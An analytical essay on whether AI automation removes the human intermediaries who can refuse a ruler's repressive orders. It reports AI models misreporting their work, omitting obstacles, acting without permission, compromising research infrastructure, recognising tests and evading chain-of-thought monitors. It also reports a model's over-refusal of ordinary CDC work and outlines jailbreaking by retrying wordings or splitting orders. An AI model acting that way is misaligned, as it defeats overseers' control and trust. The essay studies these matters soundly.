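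A ruler has less power over a foreign supplier than over a domestic one. He can arrest its local staff and seize equipment inside his borders, but he can't force engineers in California to repair a service that runs there, so his best defence is to avoid depending on them.

An army can also try to recruit the people who run its suppliers. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technology figures, including executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were to advise the army, and their commissions gave it no authority over their companies. A commission may still make an executive more loyal to the army. But American officers swear to support the Constitution, so an executive who received an illegal order would have the same reason to refuse it as the colonels in Seoul.

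### Keeping a second supplier ready

A ruler who can't count on compelling a supplier will want a substitute. He could buy from several companies, employ his own developers, or use models that anyone can download and run.

Having several suppliers protects a ruler against refusal only if any one of them can do the whole job. If one company provides the cameras' software, another the target lists and a third the robots' controls, each of them can stop the order, as under joint approval. A budget would show three suppliers in either arrangement. But if each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing, the order fails about 3 per cent of the time when any one supplier is enough and about 66 per cent when all three are needed.

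Keeping a second supplier costs money even when nobody refuses. Suppose an army uses a model for 60 tasks, and one team needs ten days to test a replacement on each. Five teams would take 120 days. The army could test the second model in advance and switch within a day, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever either company issued a new version. It would also have to train its staff on two products and pay for one that it seldom used.

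The systems must also work together. If every system exchanges data directly with every other, engineers have to build and maintain six connections for four systems and 45 for ten. If an army instead connects them all to one shared platform, ten systems need only ten connections. The army can then replace one company's model with another's fairly easily, but it depends heavily on whoever runs the platform.

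The American military has tended towards this arrangement. Anthropic usually supplied it through another contractor's platform, and in Maven's early years ECS Federal decided which AI companies took part. The platform's operator would be much harder to replace than any one model, because the military would have to move every data source to a new platform and every user would have to change their habits. If the operator refused, a second supplier of language models would be of little help.

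A state that employs its own developers relies on public employees or soldiers instead of an outside company. It can vet, command and prosecute them, but they may also have the ties to one another and the sense of duty that made some officers in Seoul refuse. The larger difficulty is that most states couldn't hire enough good developers to match the leading companies. They might still be able to build a system that matches faces to a list, which is older and simpler technology than what Anthropic sells.

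Openly available models come closest to removing the supplier. Their publisher can attach conditions to the licence, but like Anthropic's policy, these are only contract terms, which a dictator can ignore. His programmers can retrain the model, and the publisher cannot take back a downloaded copy. He still needs those programmers, as well as chips, electricity and people to connect the model to his cameras and robots. He also depends on the publisher's next release if he wants to keep up, and he can't be sure that the model has no hidden faults.

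Some orders require a better substitute than others. To clear a square, the ruler needs machines that can find people and follow simple rules, so he may not need the best language model. That model would help him more in searching millions of messages for hidden opponents. A company such as Anthropic may therefore have the least influence over a crackdown, where its refusal would save lives most directly.

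### Suppliers and rival armies

Rulers have long divided their armed forces for similar reasons. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. It usually means setting up several forces under separate commands so that no general can seize power or abandon the ruler on his own. Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard alongside Iraq's regular army, and a Special Republican Guard to protect him from both. Iran has both a regular army and the Revolutionary Guard.

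Companies can compete for a ruler's business much as guards compete for his favour. To replace Anthropic, OpenAI only had to be willing to sell; it did not have to oppose Anthropic's limits. A rival army may have to shoot at the first army, and its officers can wait to see who wins. This may be why armies with rivals did not defend the ruler especially often in the 40 cases that Croissant and his colleagues studied. Dividing suppliers may therefore work better for a ruler than dividing soldiers has.

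Dividing the work among several security services or companies makes it less efficient. Competing security services tend to withhold information from one another, and a commander who must coordinate three of them will be slower than one who controls a single force. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold information too, because a supplier is easier to replace if its data is easy to export. The ruler can require common formats, but he needs engineers who can tell whether the companies have complied.

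Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers to prevent a coup. This would make a coup harder for the head of one supplier, who would have to take control of or defeat machines that other companies built. But it would not restrain a president who commands every machine, and it would make it easier for him to do without a company that refused. Citizens can therefore end up with less protection from the state.

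Having duplicate suppliers also fails if the companies refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would chill "professional debate" about the technology's dangers. These people worked at the firms a government would naturally turn to for a substitute. Their brief did not stop OpenAI's deal, which management had announced before they filed. If staff across the industry refused the same work, or several companies adopted the same limits, having three suppliers would protect the ruler little better than having one.

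For a ruler outside the United States, three American suppliers may be no safer than one, because the American government could order all of them to stop supplying him. To guard against that, he would have to buy from companies in rival countries or keep a complete system of his own. Systems from rival countries are likely to be the hardest to connect, and each supplier will worry that the other is using the connection to spy on it.

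## Whether AI can do the intermediaries' work as well

A ruler who seizes or buys a company's software still needs people to run it, improve it and repair the machines. If AI also did that work, as Forethought's argument requires, technicians would hold power only until software replaced them. AI companies have automated much of their own programming since early 2025, so their experience gives some idea of what could happen to a ruler's technicians.

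### Labour and authority

A ruler may need a technician's labour because nobody else can do the task, or her authority because a lock, a contract or a law blocks the order until she agrees.

A careful manufacturer builds its machines to reject any software update without a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A team might spend three weeks writing an update that lets the machines recognise masked faces, while signing it takes a second. If AI writes the update in a day, the team can no longer delay it much, but the key holder can still stop it by refusing to sign it.

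Authority is easier to transfer than skill. If AI can judge whether an update worked, a ruler who controls the key can give it to a nephew who previously lacked the skill for the job. Automation can therefore weaken a key holder by making her expertise unnecessary, even though her key still works. The ruler can't replace her this way when a foreign company keeps the key in its own vault.

A ruler could try to break the supplier's lock, and AI might help him. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In OpenAI's own test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts. In an outside firm's test, it also found unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI tightened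 its limits on such help, though a ruler with his own model could ignore them. A well-made lock may hold for now, but a supplier can't safely rely on one it designed years ago.

### What AI companies have automated

AI has taken over more work from developers than from any other group so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

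Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude leads, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no person involved. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none had reached AL5.

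OpenAI's research agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, still need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that the agents also did very little high-level planning. An intervention might be a one-sentence correction, but somebody has to understand the work well enough to see that it is going wrong.

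Anthropic tested this kind of judgement using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A ruler might therefore lose little by dismissing his mediocre developers, but he would miss the good ones.

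Both companies report these figures about themselves, and both sell the tools in question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Human researchers remained in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

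Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

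Even accurate figures from Anthropic would be a poor guide to how quickly a dictator's police ministry would automate its developers' work. At Anthropic, Claude works beside the people who built it, on software they know well. The ministry may have 30 years of incompatible databases and nobody who remembers how they work, so it would probably automate more slowly.

### What happens to a developer's refusal

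AI makes it harder for developers to delay work covertly. If a developer says masks are a difficult problem that will take until autumn, her manager can give the same problem to an AI agent overnight and compare the results.

AI can also look for deliberate faults. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. If deliberate faults were as easy to catch as these accidental ones, and the reviewer caught each one independently, a developer who planted three would get all of them through about 30 per cent of the time ((2/3)³). A developer who knew what the reviewer looked for would probably have better odds.

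Automating the developers' work can also give the update authority an influence over a short crackdown that it did not have before. Suppose demonstrators put on masks, and the software fix takes 20 days to write and one day to approve. A three-day crackdown ends long before the fix arrives, so neither the developers nor the update authority can affect the outcome. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the fix arrives on the second evening. The update authority can now keep it out of the crackdown by taking two extra days to approve it.

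The ruler also comes to depend on a new supplier, the company whose AI writes his code. If the AI runs on the company's servers, the service could stop within hours, whereas a strike by the developers it replaced would take weeks to matter. He could avoid this by running an openly available model on his own computers, though it might be weaker.

### The people who approve, run and repair

The staff of a targeting cell do little work when they look at each target for 20 seconds. A second program could compare a face with a photograph just as quickly. The staff keep their power only if the rules require a person's approval, and the ruler can change those rules.

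He could also keep the approval but show the staff almost nothing. Anthropic's oversight of its own AI agents is a civilian example of how few decisions people may see. In August its software screened more than a billion of the agents' decisions before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. If software filtered the list of 10,000 flagged demonstrators at that rate, the targeting cell would see about five. Anthropic uses the filter so that people can concentrate on the most worrying cases, but in a targeting cell the same arrangement would leave an objector with almost nothing to refuse. Whoever decided which cases went to a person would have more influence over the crackdown than the analysts would.

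AI now does some of the work of keeping large computer systems running, which a contractor's staff would otherwise do. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude isolated the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a task the company would normally have expected to take two to three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the office hours that teams hold for people whose experiments have failed, and one team has stopped holding them.

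This takes power from the contractor's employees but not from its owners. SpaceX could slow Ukraine's drones because it owned the satellites, and it would still own them if AI did all its engineers' work. Employees would have less chance of changing the owner's mind. If engineers refused a job now, as nine did at Google, their manager could try giving it to AI agents, although someone he trusted would have to check the result.

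An army could also automate the approval of updates by programming a computer to sign any update that passes its tests. Companies already have a reason to consider this, because AI can write code faster than people can review it. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck. If a computer signs the updates, the people who write its tests decide in advance which updates go through, and anyone who can switch the computer off can still stop all of them.

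Events at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that people can keep this power while doing a shrinking share of the work. When the company discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it trained them on. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's staff could do this because they controlled the computers. But they couldn't respond until they learned what the agents had done, and by then the agents had already caused the damage.

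Mechanics differ because most of their power comes from physical labour. The companies' figures cover code and research, not repairs. AI may help a mechanic find a fault, but someone or something still has to remove the damaged motor. Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself, but those robots would also need repair.

Automating only the simple repairs could let a ruler get through a season without mechanics. Suppose 2 per cent of his working machines break down each day, and simple equipment can fix four out of five by swapping a battery or a standard part. If the mechanics strike, he loses 0.4 per cent of the working machines a day instead of 2 per cent. After 90 days he still has 70 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent if nothing were automated. After a year he has about 23 per cent, so he would need mechanics, or a steady supply of new machines,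 to keep up the repression for that long.

### Fewer people with more control

Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000, with each employee on top of "a pyramid of agents". Anthropic thinks those 100 might eventually do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 if the trend continues. It lists authoritarian governments surveilling whole populations among the dangers.

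Suppose everyone in a ruler's technical layer must approve an order, and each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. With 200 people, the chance that at least one refuses is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). With 20 people it is about 33 per cent, and with two it is about 4 per cent. The ruler is safer with two because fewer people might want to stop the order, although either of them still can.

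Such a small group would be better at brokering, because a ruler can give two technicians a ministry each but can't make 200 rich without anyone noticing. He can also choose them from his family and have them watched. If one of them asks for too much, he may be able to replace her quickly, because the AI does the skilled work. Her position would be much stronger if she alone held the key, or if nobody else knew how the AI's instructions fitted together. She might then become an intermediate principal and use the machines for herself, which 200 separate employees could hardly do.

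Automation can greatly reduce the number of intermediaries, but it eliminates them only if the ruler himself sets the goals, holds the keys and can tell whether the machines are doing what he wants. A ruler who doesn't understand the system would have to trust either someone else's account of it or the system's own reports.

### Training the model to refuse

The AI might itself refuse. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law, especially the core of constitutional and criminal law, even when the person directing them orders otherwise.

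Many technicians finish their work long before the ruler gives the order, which is one of their main weaknesses as a check on him. Training a model to refuse the order would address this weakness, because the developer's decision would take effect when the ruler gives it. The ruler also can't look for a willing minority, as he can among soldiers, because thousands of copies of one model will tend to respond alike.

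The copies' similarity can also help him. Suppose the model refuses 99 per cent of the ways he could word an order, and each attempt is independent. If he tries 100 wordings, he has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and he can then use it on every copy. A general who put the same question to his colonels in 100 different ways would risk provoking a conspiracy against himself. Such attempts to get round a model's rules are called jailbreaks, and newer models don't always resist them better. Infobae reported that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted them less well than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's early tests, so the company adjusted what the model would refuse.

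A ruler can also divide the order into parts, so that one copy of the model matches faces, another plans routes, and a third schedules battery charging. Each of these tasks could also be part of organizing a marathon. To identify the order as coercive, the model would need information about the purpose of the whole operation, which a ruler can hide from software as easily as from a programmer.

Whoever trains the model chooses what it refuses. A rule that it must obey the law is relatively clear, but little use against a ruler who controls the courts. A rule against illegitimate seizures of power would cover that case, but someone has to decide what counts as illegitimate. If a company decides, it gets the kind of veto over a government that Thayer objects to. If the ruler decides, the rule doesn't restrain him. In a democracy, the legislature could decide and have outsiders test the model.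 This would help most against a president who ignored the law before he could change it.

A state that holds a complete copy of a model can also retrain it, showing it thousands of examples of obedience until it stops refusing, and the original developer can't intervene. Retraining takes skilled labour of a kind that AI is making cheaper. A state that only rents the model can't retrain it without the supplier's help, but it could reject the model and look for another. It may also go further. The D.C. Circuit let the American government treat Claude's trained restrictions as grounds for excluding Anthropic.

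These objections matter less in a sudden crackdown. A ruler surprised by a crowd has no time to retrain a model or test a replacement, so a refusal he did not foresee could last three days. Given a year, he could do both. But simple machines may be enough to clear a square, and they would not understand enough to refuse. The software that searches messages for hidden opponents during a year of repression might understand enough to refuse.

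A model that refuses some requests can also refuse by mistake. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed changes to Claude's restrictions to do some ordinary work. An army won't want a model that mistakes the defence of a city for a massacre, so its buyers have honest as well as dishonest reasons to ask for fewer refusals.

### Machines that exceed their orders

A ruler who removed every refusal from a model would still need it to do what he told it. OpenAI had trouble with this in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it built for ordinary customers. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went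 ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Developers want a model to stay within its instructions without giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up but more likely to overstep. Rulers have long had a similar problem with their security chiefs, who may do too little or use their freedom for their own purposes.

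The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The new model still had some of the same faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. In some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

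These faults would make rehearsals less useful to a ruler. A model that recognises a test may behave differently when the order is real. It might report that a street is clear when its robots are stuck behind a barricade, or send them into a district he had told it to leave alone. OpenAI's tests didn't involve weapons, and a ruler in danger might accept risks that a company selling office software would not. Most of these failures would not help the demonstrators either, because a machine that exceeds its orders is at least as likely to hurt additional people as to spare anyone.

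Automation also left the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra with people, although OpenAI's agents were doing more hours of work than its researchers. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which monitors its models and can stop them. A ruler whose machines sometimes misreport their work would want something similar. Someone would have to operate it, and that person could stop the machines during a crackdown.
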